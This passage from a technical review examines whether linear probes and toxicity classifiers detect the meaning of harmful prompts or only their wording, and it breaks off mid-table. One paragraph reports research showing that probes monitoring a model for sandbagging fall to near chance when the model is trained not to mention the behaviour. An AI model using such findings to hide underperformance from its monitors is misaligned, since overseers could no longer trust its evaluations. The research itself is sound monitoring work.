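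Cleaned prompts are harmless, so the correct label is "benign", and an accuracy of 24% means the probe still flags 76% of them. One table caption in the paper calls this high accuracy on cleaned malicious content, which is true only if "malicious" still counts as the correct label. The next table therefore gives the share of prompts flagged, calculated from the published accuracies, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset.

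| Model | Collection | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

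After Wang and colleagues removed the harmful words from the prompts, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them across the collections. The words made some difference, since the probes did not flag the other 8% to 37%, but most prompts kept their "malicious" label until their phrasing changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of a harmful request.

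Memorisation could explain part of this. The cleaned sets seem to include rewrites of prompts that the probes had trained on. The MaliciousInstruct collection has 100 prompts, so a held-out fifth would contain 20, and scores on it could only be multiples of 5%. The probes scored 11% and 37% on the cleaned version. Because the probes have more weights than training prompts, they can partly memorise individual prompts. A cleaned prompt that differs from a training prompt by one word may then get the same label, and paraphrasing would remove the resemblance.

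The design also leaves out harmful content in new phrasing. It includes only harmful content in its original phrasing, harmless content in that same phrasing, and harmless content in new phrasing. A probe that responds only to phrasing would miss harmful prompts that had been rephrased, while one that also responds to content would still catch many of them. Without this test, the experiment shows that harmful phrasing is often enough to trigger the probe, but not that it is necessary.

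Single words can trigger the probes too. Wang and colleagues applied the probes to XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. The study did not include XSTest's unsafe prompts, so it does not show whether a probe would score "kill a person" higher than "kill a Python process".

### The same weakness at every depth

Wang and colleagues also trained probes at three depths, using Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. This is the part of their study most relevant to depth profiles. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

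| Model | Familiar data: first / middle / last layer | AdvBench: first / middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2 / 99.7 / 99.6 | 24.0 / 38.4 / 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9 / 99.6 / 99.5 | 23.3 / 31.7 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1 / 99.9 / 99.6 | 32.5 / 46.0 / 43.4 |

On familiar data, a probe on the first layer is already 94% to 98% accurate, so later layers can add at most 6 points. Accuracy may be nearly flat across layers because of the data more than the network, since the two collections are so easy to tell apart.

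The probes fail similarly at all three depths on AdvBench, which Wang and colleagues take as further evidence that the probes learn superficial patterns. Later layers do somewhat better, and the best of them catches 14 to 18 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the first layer, a much larger gain than on familiar data. Later layers may carry more of what harmful prompts from different sources have in common, or the probes there may flag more prompts of every kind. Only the false-alarm rate at each layer could show whether the second explanation is right. An auditor who plots a depth profile should therefore also plot one for unfamiliar data, using a test set with both harmful and harmless prompts.

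Changing the classifier did not help much. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also labelled only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly. Safety training did not make a consistent difference either. On AdvBench, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma did better than its base version (34.2% against 33.1%), but the base versions of Llama and Qwen did better than their instruction-tuned versions. The paper nevertheless describes instruction-tuned models as marginally better on AdvBench.

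### What the labels leave open

Wang and colleagues conclude from their comparison of classifiers that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but they trained all of their classifiers on the same kind of data. Labels that separate Alpaca instructions from AdvBench prompts don't identify harm as the difference of interest. It could equally be topic, sentence form, length or the writers' habits. Rules based on any of these fit the training labels, and a linear classifier will learn whichever combination separates the two sets by the widest margin.

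*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much datasets differ in the hidden states of four language models. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Probes for malicious prompts, trained on a benchmark of 18 datasets, had an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation than when the researchers left the whole test dataset out of training. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, to split the hidden states into features. Between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most to the probes were dataset-dependent shortcuts. But according to David and Fomin, the same work found that these features do not causally account for the drop in AUROC, so the remaining causes are unclear.

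An accurate probe sometimes relies on a simple confound. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe for malicious instructions on web pages, with an AUROC of 0.998. The labels marked only whether a page had an overlay where an attack could appear, and the probe had learned to detect the overlay.

### The models answer correctly when asked

There is good evidence that the networks hold more information about harm than these probes extract. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. The models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, without receiving any examples from these collections. Probes trained on other collections missed most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. A probe's failure on a new collection therefore does not show that the network lacks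 the information.

The direct answers also show that a linear readout can work. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the last hidden state with one output vector per token. Ignoring a positive scaling factor, it prefers "Yes" to "No" if

(**u**_Yes − **u**_No) · **h** > 0

where **h** is the last token's final hidden state and **u** stands for the tokens' output vectors. This is itself a linear classifier on the last layer. It differs from the failed probes in where its weights come from and in the input, which now contains a question about harm. Linear probing as such can't be the problem.

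The question could help by making the model compute something it otherwise wouldn't. David and Fomin tested this by adding a short instruction to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign" before reading the hidden state. On average over nine benchmarks with malicious prompts, AUROC on unseen benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5 9B. An instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, helped about as much (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points). Since the gain hardly depends on mentioning malice, it probably doesn't come from prompting the model to think about harm. It is also far too small to explain the difference between the probes and the direct answers.

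The models could also answer direct questions accurately without judging meaning. Word counts can separate AdvBench from Alpaca, so a model that answered "Yes" to every prompt with an alarming word would do well. A better test would ask the models the same question about the cleaned prompts. If they answered "No" to "How to make a bread" while the probe still flagged it, that would show a clear gap between the models' answers and what the probe detects.

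### When the ranking is reversed

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes linear probes for malicious intent as "sophisticated keyword counters". Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

Chance would be 0.5. Below 0.10 the ranking is reversed, and someone who flipped the probe's answers would get an AUROC above 0.90. The two classes are still easy to separate after the words are gone, but the probe now has them the wrong way round. The size of the reversal can be estimated with a formula that Tsatsos uses for another purpose. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

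AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the average score of the harmful prompts minus that of the harmless ones, divided by the spread. For an AUROC of 0.10, *d* is −1.8, which means that the average harmful prompt scores 1.8 standard deviations below the average harmless one.

A linear probe can easily end up scoring harmful prompts below harmless ones once their trigger words are removed. As an invented example, suppose harmless prompts score −1 on average and harmful ones score 5, with trigger words contributing 7 and the rest of the text −2. Training depends only on the total, so it doesn't prevent the rest of the text from lowering the scores of harmful prompts. Without the trigger words, harmful prompts average −2, which is below the harmless ones. Deleting these words may also remove the harm itself, because "how to make a" is not a dangerous request. A good detector would then be unable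 to rank the prompts either, but its AUROC should fall towards 0.5, not far below it.

This is compatible with the experiment with cleaned prompts, where probes kept flagging prompts after the harmful words had gone, because the two experiments used different edits and measures. GPT-4o replaced harmful words but left phrases such as "how to make" in place, while *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most predictive words, which may well include such phrases. Wang and colleagues counted how many prompts exceeded a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. Both results fit a probe that adds up many cues from its training collections, not one that responds mainly to intent. Trigger words would dominate in one setting and phrasing in the other.

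### Evidence written in the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 study, finds a similar dependence in probes that monitor a model's own behaviour for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text in such data often reveals the behaviour, for instance through an instruction in the system prompt or a mention in the model's written reasoning. Removing these passages lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

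As a second check, the researchers trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance. Some of the drop could come from the fine-tuning itself, which also alters the hidden states.

The lesson for content classifiers is limited because sandbagging is a fact about the model and may leave no trace in the text, whereas whether a post is threatening depends mostly on the text itself. A toxicity probe therefore has to rely on textual evidence of some kind. The comparable risk is that it detects harm only when a post states it openly. For example, it might detect "I will hurt you" but miss "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop."

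### Probes that do better than word counts

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides opposing evidence from a task unrelated to harm. An AI agent has to work out what a request requires before it can choose a tool. The researchers labelled requests by whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request changes anything in the world. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes, so a random guess gets all three right 12.5% of the time.

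Linear probes were trained on 1,600 requests and tested on 220 with deliberately misleading wording. One test request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and three baselines. Each of the first three columns covers only the requests designed to mislead on that column's question.

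| Method | Outside information (77 requests) | Processing (70) | Change in the world (73) | All three correct (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 38.6 |
| Word and character sequences | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 37.3 |
| Probe | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 60.5 |

Probes on three other models scored 58.2% to 62.3% on all three questions together. So the hidden states contain usable information that word counts miss, and more than a standard sentence embedding provides. The Llama probe scored 94.0% on ordinary requests, so the misleading wording still had a large effect.

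The probe's advantage over the best baseline is also largest on the third question, where meaning matters least. Choo and colleagues answered that question using a rule about the literal verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously wants to book one. A probe can get this right by recognising verbs. The probe's lead is 6 requests out of 77 on the first question and 8 out of 70 on the second. Both leads are in the right direction, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance.

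In this study, the models did worse than the probes when prompted directly. With four examples in the prompt, Llama labelled all three questions correctly for 68.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 94.0% for the probe. The result for harmful prompts was the reverse, probably because models have learned the idea of harm but not a classification that researchers have just invented. The probes were also trained on 1,600 examples. A model's hidden states can therefore contain more information than its answers show.

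The best evidence that probes for harmful prompts track meaning comes from Tsatsos, who trained them on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Alarming words occur in both, so they are a poor guide to the label. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, and then on OR-Bench. The text-only baseline used sequences of three to five characters. The first two columns of figures are AUROC.

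| Method | XSTest, unseen types | OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the false alarms in the last column come from prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

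Word similarity may explain part of the lead on XSTest, as in Reblitz-Richardson's test with unseen words. A probe that has learned that "kill" is worse with "person" than with "process" could generalise to other people and objects without combining the words in any deeper way. Probing layer 0 would show how large this effect is, but Tsatsos did not do this.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Probes trained on the original models reached an AUROC of about 98.9% on models fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. A probe that depended on the literal input tokens could hardly have scored this high. But the model has to decode the cipher to respond, so the probe may still have detected trigger words after the model had decoded them.

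### Why cue-conflict sets are necessary

Most of these disagreements have the same source. In ordinary test data, harmful content comes in harmful wording and harmless content in harmless wording, so accuracy can't show which of the two a probe uses. A simple model makes this precise. Let wording and meaning each be +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and let

score = α · wording + β · meaning

with positive weights α and β. If wording and meaning agree, the score has the correct sign whatever the weights are. If they disagree, it has the correct sign only when β is larger than α. Only items of the second kind reveal which weight is larger. A test set made of them is a cue-conflict set.

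On such a set, a probe that follows meaning scores near 100%, one that follows wording scores near 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%. A score below 50% therefore suggests some reliance on wording. In the study by Choo and colleagues, word counts scored 44.3% on the processing question, slightly below chance, as expected if the misleading words led to wrong answers.

A cue-conflict set for content classifiers needs both harmless content in harmful-sounding wording and harmful content in harmless-sounding wording, such as a veiled threat or implicit hate. XSTest's safe prompts and the alarming but harmless prompts in OR-Bench supply only the first kind, so a filter that allowed everything would pass both tests.

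Probes can also respond to a prompt's format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* re-examined claims that language models can tell when someone is testing them. Test questions usually have a recognisable format, so the study used a two-by-two design intended to separate the kind of prompt from its format. The probes overwhelmingly responded to benchmark format and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. An equivalent design for harmful content would complete the experiment with cleaned prompts by adding harmful requests in new phrasing.

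A cue-conflict set tests only the cues its makers thought of. A probe that is not misled by alarming verbs may still depend on sentence form or on the typical length of a harmful request. The set also loses its value once similar items enter the training data, because the probe can then learn how that set works. The smaller lead of the XSTest probes on OR-Bench may be an example.

### Training data for a probe that follows meaning

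The training data must make wording a poor predictor of the label. Choo and colleagues did this for half of their training set by generating requests in families. Each family covers one scenario, such as a particular kind of booking, and contains one request from each of the eight classes, so the topic doesn't predict the label. For moderation, each family would contain harmful and harmless posts on the same subject and in the same style, and some of the harmless posts would quote or report slurs and threats.

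*The Illusion of Intent* tried a related approach, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of prompts that differ in intent. In a small pilot study, it did substantially better than standard probes on pairs that share vocabulary. Results from the probes trained on XSTest suggest that one set of pairs is not enough, because those probes lost much of their advantage on prompts that other people had written using a different method. Training on several independent sources, each with both harmful and harmless items, would at least stop the source from predicting the label. At least one complete source should be kept out of training for the final test.

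He and colleagues argue that better data alone will not be enough. Earlier probes for weapons-related content still flagged harmless expert discussions, even though their training data contained many harmless texts from those fields. The researchers blame the way these probes combine the scores of individual tokens, which lets a few high-scoring terms decide the result. Their own probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, takes the mean of the eight highest windows, and during training penalises uneven evidence in harmless texts. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts, it caught about 36% more harmful texts, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes of the same type. Averaging alone does not guarantee that the evidence comes from several places in a text, because the windows overlap and one very high token score raises all 16 windows that contain it.

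## Does a classifier use the information a probe finds in it?

Cue-conflict sets can show whether a probe follows wording or meaning, but the classifier may follow something else. Premise 3 is that the classifier follows what the probe reads. A constructed example proves that a depth profile alone can't establish this premise, however good its controls are.

### Two classifiers with the same profile

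Imagine two toxicity classifiers with 12 layers each and identical weights in all of them. For every post, the last hidden state contains two numbers. The keyword variable *k* is +1 if the post contains a trigger word and −1 if it doesn't. The meaning variable *m* is +1 if the post is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The classifiers differ only in the output head, the final calculation that turns the hidden state into a label:

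score of the keyword classifier = 1 · *k* + 0 · *m*

score of the meaning classifier = 0 · *k* + 1 · *m*

A positive score means "toxic". The table shows what happens on a test set of 1,000 posts.

| Posts | *k* | *m* | Keyword classifier | Meaning classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 insults with a trigger word | +1 | +1 | toxic | toxic |
| 475 ordinary posts without one | −1 | −1 | harmless | harmless |
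| 25 harmless posts with a trigger word | +1 | −1 | toxic | harmless |
| 25 veiled threats without one | −1 | +1 | harmless | toxic |

The classifiers agree on the 950 posts where *k* = *m* and disagree on the other 50. Their accuracies are close, at 95% and 100%, but would be 0% and 100% on a test set made up only of posts where *k* ≠ *m*.

Suppose *k* is linearly readable from layer 1 and *m* from layer 7. A probe for harm then scores 95% at layers 1 to 6 and 100% from layer 7 onwards. Both classifiers have this curve, because a probe is trained on hidden states and labels, and the output head affects neither. Selectivity, description length and conditional probing give identical results for the two classifiers for the same reason. An auditor who took the late rise as a sign that the classifier responds to meaning would be right about only one of them. Prediction depth does depend on the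 final answer, but it could differ only on the 50 posts where the classifiers disagree.

Jiao and Anderson's guard models are a similar case in practice, since their output scores did not reflect a difference that was readable from their hidden states. The constructed example, however, shares its hidden layers by design, whereas real training adjusts the hidden layers and the output head together and so might remove information the head doesn't use. If it did so reliably, the classifier would use everything a probe found in it, and Premise 3 would hold in practice despite the proof.

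### Does training remove unused information?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They made training sets in which a chosen property could not help with the task. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. For comparison, they drew the same number of pairs from the full dataset, where tense varies. They trained a bag-of-words network and three versions of a recurrent network on each set, then trained probes for tense on the resulting sentence vectors. They repeated this for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

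The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for the recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varies in the training data | Constant in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across the four networks and three properties, the largest difference was 2.6 points. Accuracy was slightly higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons when the property varied, so the property's usefulness may have had a very small effect.

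Much of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same recurrent network trained on the full dataset. Most content classifiers also start from a pre-trained model, so a probe on a fine-tuned toxicity filter may largely detect what the original language model had already learned.

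A constant property is a mild test, because it can't mislead the network during training and there is little pressure to remove it. In a second experiment, the property varied at random. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" with accuracy considerably above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this useless information while doing about equally well on their own task, which suggests that large networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it. None of the networks was a transformer.

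In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that training removes some unused information. They trained two types of image network, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, and fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers before and after training. Training made the feature that a network had to classify easier for probes to identify, unless they already identified it perfectly. It made the other two features harder to identify, but probes still did so above chance.

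Networks also partly suppressed useful features. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but in some layers they read shape less well than before training. A feature can therefore be relevant to the task even if a probe fails to find it.

Their last experiment distinguishes features that are easy to extract from those that need computation. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits with two hidden features. A linear classifier could extract the easy one, while the difficult one required an exclusive-or, as in Leung's negated sentiment. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when that feature matched only 80% of the time. Probes could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was useless, but could read the difficult one reliably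 only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better.

This partly supports Premise 3 for features that a network has to compute. A trigger word is likely to remain readable whether or not the classifier uses it, so finding one is weak evidence of use. A feature that depends on combining many words is less likely to be there if the classifier doesn't use it. But Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks from scratch. A fine-tuned language model already has many such features from its earlier training, so it could represent sarcasm, for example, without using it to label toxicity.

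### Probing before and after fine-tuning

Probing a model before fine-tuning can help predict what information the resulting classifier will use. Lovering and colleagues (2021) compared how easily probes could extract an intended feature and a spurious one from pre-trained models. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports that, in their experiments on artificial and more natural tasks, the relative ease of extraction was connected to how much fine-tuning data a model needed before it relied on the intended feature instead of the spurious one. If the spurious feature is easy to extract, a developer should expect to need more examples in which it gives the wrong answer.

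The measure builds on Voita and Titov's description length:

relative description length = description length of the spurious feature / description length of the intended feature

A value below 1 means that the spurious feature is easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied this measure to GPT-2 and found a similar preference in reinforcement learning. In its toxicity task, one pair of features had description lengths of 96 and 216, a ratio of about 0.45. The ratios for the task's four pairs ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, so the spurious feature was not always easier to extract. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cautions that it is hard to extend the idea to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The prediction may therefore not apply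 to a moderation system that uses a general language model with instructions.

After fine-tuning, a classifier can rely less on information that a probe extracts more easily. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference. Such models tend to conclude that a premise implies a hypothesis when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. For example, they may conclude from this overlap that "The judge near the lawyers slept" implies "The lawyers slept", although it does not.

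Debiasing methods try to prevent this by first training a weak model that captures the shortcut, then giving less weight to examples that the weak model gets right. One method, debiased focal loss, minimises

loss = −average of (1 − *p*_weak)^γ · log *p*_main

where *p*_weak and *p*_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label, and γ controls the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model labels correctly with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01. An example with a probability of 0.3 has a weight of 0.49, so it counts 49 times as much.

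Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut itself, for example whether all the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. They measured extractability as compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the hidden states divided by the number needed with the hidden states. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. The table shows the results for MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. Accuracy is measured on misleading sentence pairs, in which the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

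| BERT model | Compression, shared words | Accuracy, shared words | Compression, copied sequence | Accuracy, copied sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned with one of the best debiasing methods | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The debiased model made far fewer of the mistakes that relying on overlap would cause, yet overlap was easier to detect in its hidden states. Increasing γ made it easier still. Debiasing had little effect on how easily nine general linguistic properties could be extracted, so the hidden states had not become easier to read in every respect.

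Robustness and extractability were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76, but each correlation rests on only six to eight models. The exception was negation words on MultiNLI (−0.26). On another dataset, two debiased models became more robust although the overlap was no easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) later found that existing debiasing methods also made bias easier to extract, but its own method made it harder, so a network can become less biased without its bias becoming easier to extract.

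A possible explanation is that a network has to detect a misleading cue to discount it. If the same happens in moderation, a toxicity filter that has learned to allow quoted slurs may represent slurs more clearly than one that flags every slur. An auditor who preferred the filter in which a probe detects slurs less easily would then choose the one that flags them all, which is the worse filter.

### Erasing a property

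A more direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for six linguistic properties in BERT. Their method starts with an ordinary linear probe. If **w** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**) **w**

removes the part of the hidden state **h** that lies along it. A new probe trained on **h**′ may find the same property along another direction, so the procedure removes that one too, and continues until a linear probe does no better than always giving the most common answer. This is iterative nullspace projection.

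Deleting many directions would damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The next table shows how well BERT predicted the words in a text after these deletions at the last layer. Its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
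|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about basic parts of speech reduced it by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by about 4. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much accuracy BERT lost when the information was removed.

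The result for grammatical dependencies is much less clear. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and the random deletion did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues still count dependencies among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the 5-point difference is weak evidence for this.

They also repeated the erasure at each layer. When BERT could see the word, probes identified basic parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. The damage from erasing this information, beyond that from random deletion, peaked at 41 points at layer 11. When the word was hidden, probes were accurate only towards the last layers, but erasure did most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probe accuracy by layer did not show where the information mattered most in either case.

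If erasing a property from an early layer does no damage, the result is also hard to interpret, because later layers can restore the property. When the word was visible, erasing basic parts of speech from any of the first seven layers reduced the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points. Later layers may rebuild the property from what is left, since the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find.

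### When two cues are correlated

Erasure can also give the wrong answer when wording and meaning are correlated, as they usually are in moderation data. Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to the 1,000 posts to test whether the keyword classifier uses meaning. The first probe finds *m*, and the procedure deletes it. But *k* still predicts harm with 95% accuracy, so the next probe finds *k*, and the procedure deletes that too. Both constructed classifiers now give every post a score of zero. The keyword classifier therefore appears to depend on meaning, although its output head ignores *m*.

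Elazar and colleagues check for this kind of side effect by giving the correct value of the property back to the network, retraining the output layer, and seeing whether accuracy recovers. The check would not help in the constructed case, because the retrained keyword classifier could use the restored value of *m* to label every post correctly. That recovery would wrongly suggest that the classifier had lost only information about meaning.

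Running the erasure on data where *k* and *m* vary independently, for example 250 posts of each of the four kinds, solves this problem. Once *m* is gone, *k* predicts harm correctly only half the time, so the procedure stops and only the meaning classifier fails. Such data are harder to collect than an ordinary moderation dataset because wording and meaning must conflict in half of the posts.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

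Many studies delete only the direction of a single probe. They take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there after the deletion. He deleted a probe's direction in small networks trained on brackets and parity, then trained a new probe at the same layer. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one transformer, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in one Mamba network.

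Jiang explains this with two coordinates. Let a hidden state store the same binary value *y* twice:

**h** = (*y*, *y*)

If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second coordinate. The deletion makes a network fail if its output depends on the first coordinate, even though *y* is still available, but has no effect on a network that uses the second coordinate, even though that network depends on *y* completely.

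A drop is more informative than no drop for Premise 3, which is about whether the network uses the information, not whether it needs it. A drop much larger than the one caused by deleting random directions suggests that the output depends on the deleted direction. It doesn't show that the network depends on the property the probe was trained to detect, since the same direction may carry correlated cues. If there is no drop, the network may be using another copy of the information.

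Jiang then applied iterative nullspace projection to the same networks and measured

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and a task that requires tracking the order of three objects, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Erasing the whole subspace gave a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of network and task, where 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing. Erasing random subspaces of the same size gave a drop of at most 0.04. A researcher who deleted only one direction would have wrongly concluded that these networks hardly used the information.

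In one run, by contrast, deleting 23 directions in a Mamba network trained on parity reduced a new probe to chance (0.514), but the network solved the task as well as before. The network could therefore do without information that a probe could read, at least in linear form at that layer.

Erasure becomes less conclusive in larger models. In pre-trained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, erasure reduced the probe to chance before reaching Jiang's limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs. On the bracket task, random deletions of this size could cause a relative drop of 0.42 on their own. Current guard models have billions of parameters and much longer hidden states, so complete erasure may require deleting very many directions.

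In a 12-layer Pythia model fine-tuned on brackets, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer (98.8%), but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, averaging 30 points with a standard deviation of 19. Because this tests only one direction, it shows where the output is easily disrupted but not where the network needs the information.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces internal signals instead of deleting them. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a hidden state or one component's output from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer shifts toward the first. For a toxicity classifier, the inputs could be "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?". If copying one attention head's output from the first question makes the classifier flag the second, that output is sufficient to change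 the decision. Eshuijs and colleagues used this method to trace how an actor's name affected a film-review classifier.

The method keeps the signals closer to those the network normally produces, but a whole hidden state contains much more than the property of interest. In a pre-trained Mamba model, Jiang found that copying the hidden state at a late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the two runs' outputs on parity. The hidden state at this layer therefore largely determines the answer, but the result doesn't show which of the many things a probe could read there is responsible.

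Patching only a few directions is more specific, but it can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Jiang cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened and the output changed as if a feature had changed.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used a form of patching to measure how many layers it takes before a model can use an answer that a probe can already read. They gave language models short Python programs whose result is a single digit. At each layer, a linear probe tried to predict the digit from the last token's hidden state. The researchers also copied that hidden state into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

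In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the copied state first led to the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers after the probe was first correct, or about 38% of the model's depth. This average covers only cases where both methods succeeded at the same layer at least once. The gap was similar in 15 other models and five other kinds of program, and across models it averaged between 24% and 42% of the depth.

The gap suggests that a depth profile can rise well before the network has the information in a form its later layers can turn into an answer. The gap may overstate the delay, though, because the later layers can still attend to the program in the original run. The finding also may not apply to toxicity classifiers, since Chen and colleagues studied only code and toxicity labels differ from calculated digits.

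### Attention heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) ran ablations on toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains comments people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements, many of them subtly hateful, about 13 minority groups. Each model has 144 attention heads. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the effect on 10,000 unaltered test texts, half of them toxic.

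| Classifier | Accuracy | Most important head | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
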